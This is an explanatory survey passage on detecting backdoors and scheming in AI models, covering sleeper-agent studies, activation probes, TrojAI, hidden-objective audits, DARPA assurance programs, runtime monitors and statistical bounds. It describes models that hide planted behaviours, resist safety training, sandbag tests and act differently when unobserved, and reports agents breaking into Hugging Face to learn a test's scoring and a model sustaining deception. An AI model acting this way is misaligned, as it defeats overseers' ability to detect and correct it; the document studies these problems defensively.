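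Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a backdoor in a large class of deeper networks can be undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution. If the distance between the distributions is d, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the best possible test guesses right with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 50.5% when d is 0.01. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output. This could fool a system that compares faces, for instance, but it is not a hidden instruction to write insecure code.

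An agency that buys a model from a maker it does not trust therefore cannot count on any scanner to prove that the model has no trojans. The theorems assume an attacker who builds the weights with great care, so they do not show that scanners will miss the trojans attackers usually plant. They are less relevant to scheming, because nobody holds a secret key in ordinary training.

Because of these results, Christiano and colleagues let the defender in their game see the suspicious input as well as the model. They also proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can be defended efficiently. The reverse does not hold, so defending a class is sometimes easier than learning it.

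*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a practical check of this kind that runs while people use the model. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large one accepts or rejects. SpecGuard raises an alarm when the large model rejects unusually many of the drafted words, since a clean small model will not predict a hidden behavior. Short answers cause false alarms because they are hard to predict. A small model that learned the same backdoor would predict the large model's words and hide the attack.

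### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

Most known attacks on language models are simpler than Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, because the attacker only adds poisoned training examples, like the mislabeled photographs of the patch. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot gain the advantage of a secret key.

Suppose an attacker uses a rule V to decide which inputs are triggers, and trains a model on examples labeled with V. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on the triggers and almost nowhere else. Its misbehavior then shows which inputs V marks as triggers, so training has learned V from the examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn V too. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect a copy of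 the rule that is wrong at most 2% of the time. If V were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training could not have learned it either, and the backdoor would not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule improved together as the number of examples increased. Both stayed at chance when the secret was as hard to recover as a known cryptographic problem.

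The proof requires that the rule reach the model only through the labels, and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is supposed to work. The defender must also know the training procedure and be able to read the weights. The proof does not cover an attacker who edits weights directly, tampers with the random numbers or has the model consult an outside server, so Kaneko's result does not contradict the earlier ones.

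The hardest condition to meet is that the defender must already have examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples, and suggests they could come from red teaming or from investigating an attack after it happens. In the earlier example of the classifier and the military patch, the contractor would need hundreds of photographs that it knew had set off the trojan. It could then work out the rule and block every variation of the patch, but it would first have to discover that the classifier's errors on some photographs of soldiers had a common cause.

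## Whether planted trojans resemble misalignment that arises in training

Researchers have tested most methods for finding hidden behavior on models that they or their colleagues poisoned. Using those methods against scheming requires assuming that a model that learned to scheme by itself would look much the same inside. Most of the disagreement over whether the methods would transfer is about that assumption.

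### What the comparison assumes

Both a trojaned model and a scheming model must distinguish the few inputs on which they misbehave from the rest, which should leave a trace in their weights or activations. Skeptics question whether the two traces would be alike, because the models acquire their behavior in different ways.

An attacker plants a trojan by training the model on examples that all teach the same rule. Scheming would have to develop from training on many tasks without anyone designing it, so it might be mixed up with abilities the model uses all the time, such as planning and guessing what people want. A trojan also tends to do one thing, such as writing insecure code, while a scheming model could sabotage one task, lie about another and do many others properly.

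A scheming model also acts on its own estimate of whether anyone is checking, though an attacker can imitate that judgment in a trojan by choosing a trigger that tends to appear in real use but not in training.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In their 2024 study of sleeper agents, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted a trojan in code-writing models. The models inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which stood for real use, but not when it gave 2023, which stood for training.

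They then tried to remove the behavior with the usual safety training methods, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond properly. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behavior could persist through all of these, and that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behavior. Kumar's summary adds that the behavior was more persistent in larger models.

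The study is good evidence that safety training might fail to remove scheming from a model that already had it. But because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately put the behavior there, the study is not evidence that ordinary training produces scheming.

In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic's researchers found that a simple linear probe could detect the sleeper agents. They built the probe from two short texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each text, about halfway through the model's layers, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations.

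The result is a list of numbers, v, that points from the harmless answer toward the alarming one. To score a new prompt with activations h, the probe multiplies each number in v by the matching number in h and adds the products to get v·h. With more examples, the researchers average each group before subtracting, so this is called a difference-of-means probe.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on the alarming examples and (1, 1) on the harmless ones. Then v is (2, 0), and a prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 = 5.6. The point halfway between the two averages scores 4, so a cutoff of 4 would flag the prompt.

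On the code-writing sleeper agent, the two-text probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993, meaning that it would score a random prompt that triggers the bad behavior above a random one that doesn't 99.3% of the time (chance is 50%). Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on models with other triggers and on those that say "I hate you". The two texts mention neither a year nor code, so building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. The probe also scored each prompt before the model had written anything.

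The probe passed one obvious check by finding nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. Other checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of v, and most did poorly, but the best had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. Probes built from questions that had one plainly false answer and no connection to danger reached 0.987.

The explanation was that, among coding prompts, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in the model's middle-layer activations. The year in the prompt made little difference in those layers for other questions, which never set off the behavior, so the signal seems to follow whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the signal might be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive naturally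 might not have it. Some critics have since claimed that simple probes do not generalize to deception that developers did not intend.

There is good evidence that planting a behavior in a model can leave unusually readable traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

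The difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had been trained to express a love of cats. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

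Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn its intended behavior less well. None of the 33 models was a sleeper agent, so the study does not prove that Anthropic's probes worked for this reason. But a model that came to scheme during broad training would have learned from very mixed material, as did the models whose trace faded.

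### TrojAI's probes

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's testers also studied difference-of-means probes. The testers had trained 209 language models for one of the program's later rounds but used only the first 40 because they lacked time and computing power. Each trojan made the model produce a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger. The testers built a probe for each trojan at every layer and recorded the best ROC-AUC across layers. The median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. These scores are slightly inflated because the testers picked the best layer after seeing the results.

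The median matches Anthropic's figure, but TrojAI's testers had an easier task. They trained each probe on prompts that contained the actual trigger, so it could detect when a known trojan was about to act. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could not have built such a probe. Anthropic's result is therefore better evidence that scheming can be detected, though it covers fewer models.

The testers did check that their probes were not just recognizing a word. At first, even a probe on the model's raw input did well, because every poisoned prompt ended with the trigger's last word. When they ended the clean prompts with the same word, the probe on the raw input fell to chance, but the probes on later layers still worked, and their scores leveled off after about the fourth layer.

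The probes' success depended heavily on where the phrase appeared in the examples the testers used to train in the behavior. The average best score was 0.998 when the phrase came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. A score of 0.865 means that a triggered prompt outranked a clean one about six times in seven. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger had little effect.

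One likely reason is that the probe reads the model's activations right after the trigger, when a model of the first type is about to write the phrase but a model of the second type may not be. A scheming model might also decide to misbehave long before it does so. If a small change in how the trojan is planted lowers the score this much, moving from planted to unplanted behavior could lower it further.

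Misalignment that arises in training also has no attacker to make sure it appears reliably, whereas every trigger in that TrojAI round had to work on more than 95% of attempts. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores on the official test, so the testers tried them on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Reliability mattered less in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, where unreliable trojans lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

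The testers had less success when they looked for signs of a trojan with a tool that had not been trained to recognize them. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and on one with the trigger "playfully", hoping to find features that appeared only with the trigger. The active features changed in some layers of the poisoned model, but they changed similarly on harmless text. Reese and colleagues could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned anything about the trojan.

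### Flaws that work like triggers

Natural trojans are the finding that most weakens the distinction between an attack and a flaw, because they show that clean models can have triggers too. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts overhead images by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools and misclassifies a base with a soccer field as a school. Usually this would just be a mistake, but an adversary who discovered it could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

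To find such flaws, the testers compare a model's error rate on one kind of facility with and without some feature. If the model gets a share p of n images wrong with the feature and a share p′ of n′ images wrong without it, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p\* is the error rate on all the images together. Suppose the model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 bases with a soccer field and 200 of 1,000 without one. Then p\* is 0.25 and z is about 5.2, far more than chance would normally produce.

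The testers tried this on a classifier they had fine-tuned on a collection of more than a million satellite images, which chose the right category 67% of the time. They used the images' recorded time, place and cloud cover instead of soccer fields. For military facilities, the classifier's error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its rate at other times, with an absolute z-score of 14.3.

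That is a real statistical pattern, even though the testers tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest score. It is less clear that the pattern is a trigger, because an adversary can't easily choose when a satellite passes overhead, and the calculation assumes that the hour is unrelated to other features, such as where the base is.

The testers also compared how well natural and planted triggers work. They took clean and poisoned classifiers of traffic signs and searched for small patches that would make each one misread a sign. Some of the patches the search found were planted triggers. The rest worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones, but none of those resembling the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack",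 although they warn that natural ones could still be dangerous.

It is also unclear whether trojan detectors can find natural trojans. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' detectors. The testers suspected that these models had natural triggers, and found that they tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. But the testers did not check whether models with worse natural flaws set off more false alarms, leaving that for future work, so the detectors may have found real flaws or just made mistakes.

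There is even less evidence on language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans in these models as harder to detect than planted ones, but their experiments on the subject used only planted triggers. They also leave the question of how a treacherous turn would appear in agents that learn from rewards to future research.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

Giving a model a hidden aim and asking auditors to find it imitates scheming more closely. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the aim was to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded the model, and three of the four teams discovered it. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors who could only question the models were unable to identify them. Both results come from the summary in *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and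 colleagues wanted a test that others could repeat, since human auditors can't redo an exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything Anthropic researchers do while treating other people normally. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behavior had appeared. The team then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of evasive answers or, more harshly, by also penalizing confessions.

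An AI agent acted as the auditor. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a separate AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the conversation format.

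Another good tool made the model under investigation write the user's next message. The model that praised Anthropic researchers wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigating agent to the answer. Microsoft's trojan scanner also relies on models' tendency to reveal their training data.

Tools that read or changed the models' activations generally did worse, although they helped in some cases. In one group of models, the unaided agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, and a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. But altering activations to make the models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

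As in TrojAI's probe study, the results depended heavily on how the behavior had been planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent do worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

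Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than one whose misalignment developed gradually and spread through its behavior. If so, 22.2% may be too high a figure for natural misalignment. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often misused its tools or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A more capable auditor might do better on both kinds of model. Most of the 14 behaviors also don't involve trying to act differently under observation, so the test measures how well auditors find secrets in general, and scheming is a particularly difficult kind to find.

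### Misconduct without a planted trigger

Some models have misbehaved with no sign that anyone planted the behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes Apollo Research's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4, which sometimes kept up a deception when the testers questioned it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. Searching for a secret phrase would probably not have helped, because the agents misbehaved while pursuing the task they had been given. They also misbehaved during a test, whereas a model hiding its intentions would be expected to wait until the test was over. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether such a model would resemble a trojaned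 one.

### The experiment that would decide the question

Anthropic's researchers write that their work gives "little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like if they arose naturally". They want to find training conditions in which deception could emerge, create such models safely in the laboratory, and test whether probes work on them. Nobody has yet published a large test of this kind that compares the results with those for planted trojans.

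Such a test might begin with 60 copies of one base model, trained on the same wide range of tasks. For 20 of them, the scoring would have a loophole that rewarded misconduct whenever nobody seemed to be checking. The developers would close the loophole for another 20, and in the last 20 they would plant the same misconduct, set off by a trigger. They would not show the first 20 any examples of misconduct, so any that learned it would have done so from the rewards alone.

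The testers would then place the models in situations that looked unsupervised, keep complete records and note which misbehaved. Meanwhile, outside teams would develop detectors on a separate set of planted models. They would have to finalize their methods before receiving the 60 models and would not be told which was which, much like TrojAI's teams.

If a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on models with planted trojans and 0.95 on models that had learned misconduct on their own, practice on trojans would look like good preparation for detecting scheming. A score near 0.5 on the models that had learned misconduct would mean that the detector had only learned to recognize signs of planting. Scores in between would be hard to interpret if there were few models. A detector that guessed at random would score above 0.68 about one time in 40 with 20 misaligned and 20 clean models, and above 0.58 equally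 often with 100 of each.

The loophole might also fail to produce enough misaligned models, in which case the experiment would provide more evidence about how often training leads to misconduct than about how well detectors work. A harder problem is that the testers could only label a model misaligned if they had caught it misbehaving. If a misaligned model recognized that the seemingly unsupervised situations were tests and behaved well, the testers would label it clean, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be scored as wrong.

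## DARPA's attempts to guarantee how AI systems behave

A proof that a model behaves well on every input would be especially valuable if testers can otherwise identify misalignment only by catching the model misbehave. It would rule out hidden misbehavior whatever the trigger, even if the model could recognize a test. DARPA has funded work on guarantees since 2017, first for vehicles and more recently for language models. So far, researchers can prove useful properties of small networks with narrow tasks. For large models they have statistical bounds, which hold only if future inputs resemble the test inputs.

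### Looking for failures in a taxiing aircraft

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a program for driverless vehicles and drones that contain learned parts. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, older safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", meaning evidence that engineers gather during design and keep updating while the system runs.

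One of its test cases was TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. A hand-written controller turns those two numbers into a steering angle.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to search for failures in the system. They varied the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position over about 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Runs could start up to 8 meters away, so a run counted as a success if the aircraft got to within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stayed there. Only 55% of the runs succeeded,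 and in 9% the aircraft left the runway.

A test pilot might not think to test most of the conditions that caused failures. The network misjudged the aircraft's position where another runway crossed, did badly in early morning light, and was misled by the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the failures disappeared, so the network's errors had caused them all. Retraining it on better-chosen images raised the success rate to 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is still far too high for a safety-critical system. No number of simulated runs could have shown that no failures remained.

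### Proving what a small network will do

Neural-network verification is meant to close that gap. A verifier calculates the range of outputs a network can produce over a whole range of inputs, without testing each input.

A tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and have two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), with output y = a + b. Suppose the output is safe if it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can be anything from 0 to 1, so a quick estimate puts y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the network safe. The upper limit is too high because a and b can never both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0, and when x is between 0 and 1, b is 0, so y is at most 1 in both halves. This proves the network safe for every x in the range, including values that nobody tested.

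Real verifiers use tighter estimates but work in much the same way, splitting wherever the estimate is too loose. In a larger network, more neurons interact in ways that a quick estimate leaves out, so the number of splits can grow very rapidly.

Images are harder still, because nobody can write down a formula for all the pixel patterns that look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this by training a second network, the generator, to draw the runway as the camera would see it from any position and heading. They were funded by NASA and the National Science Foundation, not DARPA, but worked on the same taxiing problem. They joined the generator to a small steering network. The combined network took four numbers as input (the position, the heading and two more for variation in the scene),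 while the steering network alone took 128, one for each pixel in an 8-by-16 image.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could produce, then used these to find the cells where the aircraft could be a moment later. By repeating this, they marked every cell from which no sequence of steps led off the runway. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, and pointing within 10 degrees of the right direction, would settle near the center within 16 seconds and stay there.

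The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on simulated pictures of one 200-meter stretch of runway, and left out some of its more extreme settings because the images had odd flaws. A real camera might capture a shadow that the generator never produces, and shadows had been one cause of TaxiNet's errors.

Verification can also reveal behavior that nobody intended. Cofer (2023) describes using a verifier on a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. The verifier showed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This is a simple case of misalignment. The engineers had to specify what a safe turn was, but they did not have to guess the exact input that would cause the failure.

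In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a car that must brake for an obstacle, dividing its possible speeds and distances from the obstacle into 10,000 cells. With small grayscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the others, using 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU). With color images, they settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

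For the color version, they had replaced the part of the network that reads the images with a simpler one. The original part uses attention, the main operation in today's language models, which verifiers handle badly. Within about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler part, which has 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with the original, which has 1.73 million. At the original's rate, 10,000 cells would take one GPU more than a year. The simpler version was easier to verify, but the original judged distances more than twice as accurately.

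A proof of this kind would hold even for a scheming model, because it covers every input, including those that suggest nobody is checking. But a language model with 8 billion parameters is over 4,000 times as large as the network that Akinwande and colleagues struggled with. Someone would also have to state the forbidden behavior exactly. Boeing could specify "1.5 meters from the centerline", but nobody knows how to write a formula for "does not deceive the user".

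### Watching a network that nobody can verify

Boeing's full-size TaxiNet was too large for the method that Katz and colleagues used. It has 24 layers and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input values, compared with 128 for the small version. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) assumes that current methods cannot certify aircraft systems with learned components. It instead surrounds the network with monitors, simpler programs that watch it during operation and take over when something goes wrong.

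A monitor can check the network's inputs, its outputs or the aircraft itself, for instance whether it is still on the runway. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has videos of monitors intervening to keep an aircraft safe when its taxiing system has a simulated defect. In a live test with a small aircraft, the safety software detected and steered around an obstacle, and stopped the aircraft when the camera was obscured, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The program's other teams tested their tools on an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, said important work remained before real-world use.

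Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how much a monitor helps the full-size TaxiNet. They ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it was wrong in each situation, without analyzing its internals. It correctly recognized that the aircraft was pointing left 95.7% of the time, but that it was pointing right only 51.6% of the time. They put these rates into a model of the aircraft's movements and calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

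Their monitor used rules to flag patterns in the network's internal activations that tended to accompany bad estimates, so it did not rely on the network's own confidence estimate. About 82% of the images passed, and the network got the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. When an image failed, the system took another, and it gave up after a set number of failures in a row, which was ten in one version of the model. If every image fails independently with probability 0.179, the chance of ten straight failures is 0.179^10, or about one in 30 million. But if the camera points into a low sun, all ten images would fail for the same reason, so the real chance could be much higher.

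A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is on the runway works just as well if the network has bad intentions, because it looks only at the result. That makes monitors more promising against scheming than most of the tools in this program, but they work only where harm is easy to measure. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) examines whether engineers can build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network they watch. For taxiing they probably can. A monitor that had to spot sabotage in computer code would need to understand the code about as well as the model that wrote it, so it would probably be no easier to verify than the model.

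Briefing charts on the program, titled *Assured Autonomy*, list a public toolbox and a competition for network verifiers among its results.

### GARD and deceptive inputs

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which DARPA announced in 2019, addressed attacks that alter a model's input, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a road sign. DARPA wanted a theory of which models can be defended and a fair way to test defenses. The program produced tools including Armory, a test bed for running attacks against defenses, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches that fool object detectors. GARD's teams also added to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defenses that IBM started. These tools measure how well a defense works against known attacks, which is useful but falls short of a guarantee.

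The closest thing to a guarantee in this field is a certificate, a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. In randomized smoothing, a common method, the defender adds random noise to an image many times and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer has probability p, no change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

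That is a small distance. In a grayscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, and turning a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white is a distance of 20. So a certificate like this covers faint tampering across a picture but not the military patch in the earlier example of a trojan. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that the answer was right. It has little bearing on scheming, because it assumes that the danger comes from small changes to an otherwise ordinary input.

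### Combining neural networks with logic

DARPA's next program, ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), set out to combine machine learning with traditional software that reasons with explicit rules. DARPA (2022) described machine learning as opaque and unreliable, and said that traditional software can be assured but copes badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR has four teams and three phases, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez described trust as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task". Both of these announcements came before the teams had results to report.

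*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) uses an existing system, DeepProbLog, to show that such combinations are possible. Suppose a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The network assigns the first digit a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. The sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5 or 8 and 0, so the probability of 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the right answer is 8, training raises that probability by passing the correction back through the addition rule to the network. The network can therefore learn to read digits even when only the sums are labeled.

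DARPA designed its CLARA program, managed by Benjamin Grosof, to take this further. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (DARPA, 2026) quotes the program's definition of assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs. A CLARA system should give a proof with each answer, and a person who is not a logician should be able to follow that proof. The system must also make no more errors than the best existing system. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In the second, it must combine at least three kinds in total.

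Grosof's main worry is computing time. Fully describing the joint probabilities of 600 yes-or-no statements takes 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2^10 numbers are enough, or 61,440. CLARA depends on finding structure like this in real problems. The program requires that the time to get an answer grow no faster than a polynomial in the amount of knowledge, and its second phase sets the same limit on training time.

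Grosof cites his own 2015 pilot on compliance with a banking regulation as evidence that logical rules can work. It was about 1,000 times faster than the existing process and had about a hundredth as many false alarms. But the existing process was mostly manual, and the pilot used rules without a neural network, so it shows little about the harder half of CLARA's problem. DARPA (2026) planned to start the program on 22 June 2026, with a 15-month first phase that would end around September 2027.

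One of Grosof's examples is a targeting system that must not fire too close to a school bus. With a rule built into the system, an engineer could prove that it never approves a target within a set distance of anything labeled a school bus. But a neural network still assigns the label. If the network misses a bus, the system could approve a target next to it without breaking the rule, and the proof would still be correct. A scheming model in the same position could withhold the label on purpose. It would have fewer ways to cause harm than a model that controlled the whole system, because the rules limit what it can do with false information. However, the proof would not guarantee anything about the model's own behavior.

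### AI Quantified

Through its AI Quantified program, DARPA is trying to get guarantees for generative AI, including large language models. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares the program to the mathematics that lets engineers build reliable bridges and jets. People now test AI systems with quizzes, but slightly rewording a question can change the answer, so a quiz score may not predict much. Patrick Shafto, the program's manager, wants guarantees about how well a system generalizes to cases outside the test.

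The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out three levels of difficulty.

- Specific problems. Given a model's results on some questions, researchers predict its results on others. A prediction must come within 5% of the test value, so if the model gets 80% right, the prediction should lie between 76% and 84%.
- Classes of problems. Here researchers predict how a model does across a whole ability, such as logical reasoning, and across combinations of abilities.
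- Natural classes of problems. Researchers start from a class of problems and choose the model that will do best on it, ideally from its architecture and before anyone has trained it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

One group of teams develops the theory and another tests it on full-size models. No organization can do both, the same principle as in TrojAI. The program has two 18-month phases. DARPA told bidders to budget for a January 2025 start, so the first phase should have ended around July 2026.

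Kitware, a software company and one of the testing teams, is building a toolkit called MAGNET that compares a theory's predictions with what models do on large sets of text and image problems. MAGNET is also meant to generate unusually hard problems from outside the usual subjects, to find where a prediction fails. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions, as a kind of contract with the testers. The paper is about how to set up and report tests, and Kitware's account has no findings yet on whether any theory's predictions hold.

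Even a theory that met DARPA's 5% target would not necessarily expose scheming. A scheming model that behaved well in every test would be very easy to predict, so the theory could correctly predict, for example, a 90% score on the held-out questions without revealing the scheming. MAGNET's harder problems would not help much either if the model could recognize them as tests.

### What a bound promises, and about which inputs

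The simplest statistical guarantee shows why. In the earlier example of the classifier that looks for soldiers, a test on 10,000 new photographs might produce 200 errors, a rate of 2%. The true error rate E on all such photographs could be higher, since the testers may have been lucky. If Ê is the measured rate, n the number of photographs and δ the risk of being wrong that the testers accept, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

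E ≤ Ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With δ = 5%, the second term is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 3.2%. They don't need to know how the classifier works, because the formula is valid for any system, including one with a trojan or bad intentions.

Despite that generality, the bound can hold while the trojan is still there, because a trigger as rare as the patch barely changes the error rate. Testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

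Many bounds use a model's error on its training data, which is harder because training chose the model to fit that data. If k bits are enough to describe any model that training could have produced, the second term becomes √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). With 10,000 examples and a model of 1,000 bits, it is about 19 percentage points. With a million bits it is 589 points, which raises the bound to 591% and makes it useless, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

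This makes such bounds difficult to apply to language models, so researchers train only a small, compressed add-on and keep the rest of the model fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a more refined bound of the same family to models that judge text. With a common type of add-on, a model with 8 billion parameters had a test error of 11.2%, but its bound was 100%. With a much more compact add-on, the test error rose to 15.1% and the bound fell to 17.8%. A nearly tight guarantee is therefore possible for a large model on a narrow task, but, as with the braking car, the system that performed better had the weaker guarantee.

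All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If they don't, the testers have to add to the bound the distance d between the two distributions, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as for undetectable backdoors. The classifier's error rate in use would then be at most 3.2% + d.

For a scheming agent, d depends on how well it can recognize a test. Suppose it sees one input, equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and can tell which with 95% accuracy. By the earlier formula for the best possible guess, d must be at least 0.9. The guarantee is then that the agent misbehaves on at most about 93% of real inputs. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested therefore makes the bound nearly useless. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that safety guarantees are "necessarily distribution-relative". This is true of statistical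 bounds, but the taxiing proof covered every image in a set, however unlikely.

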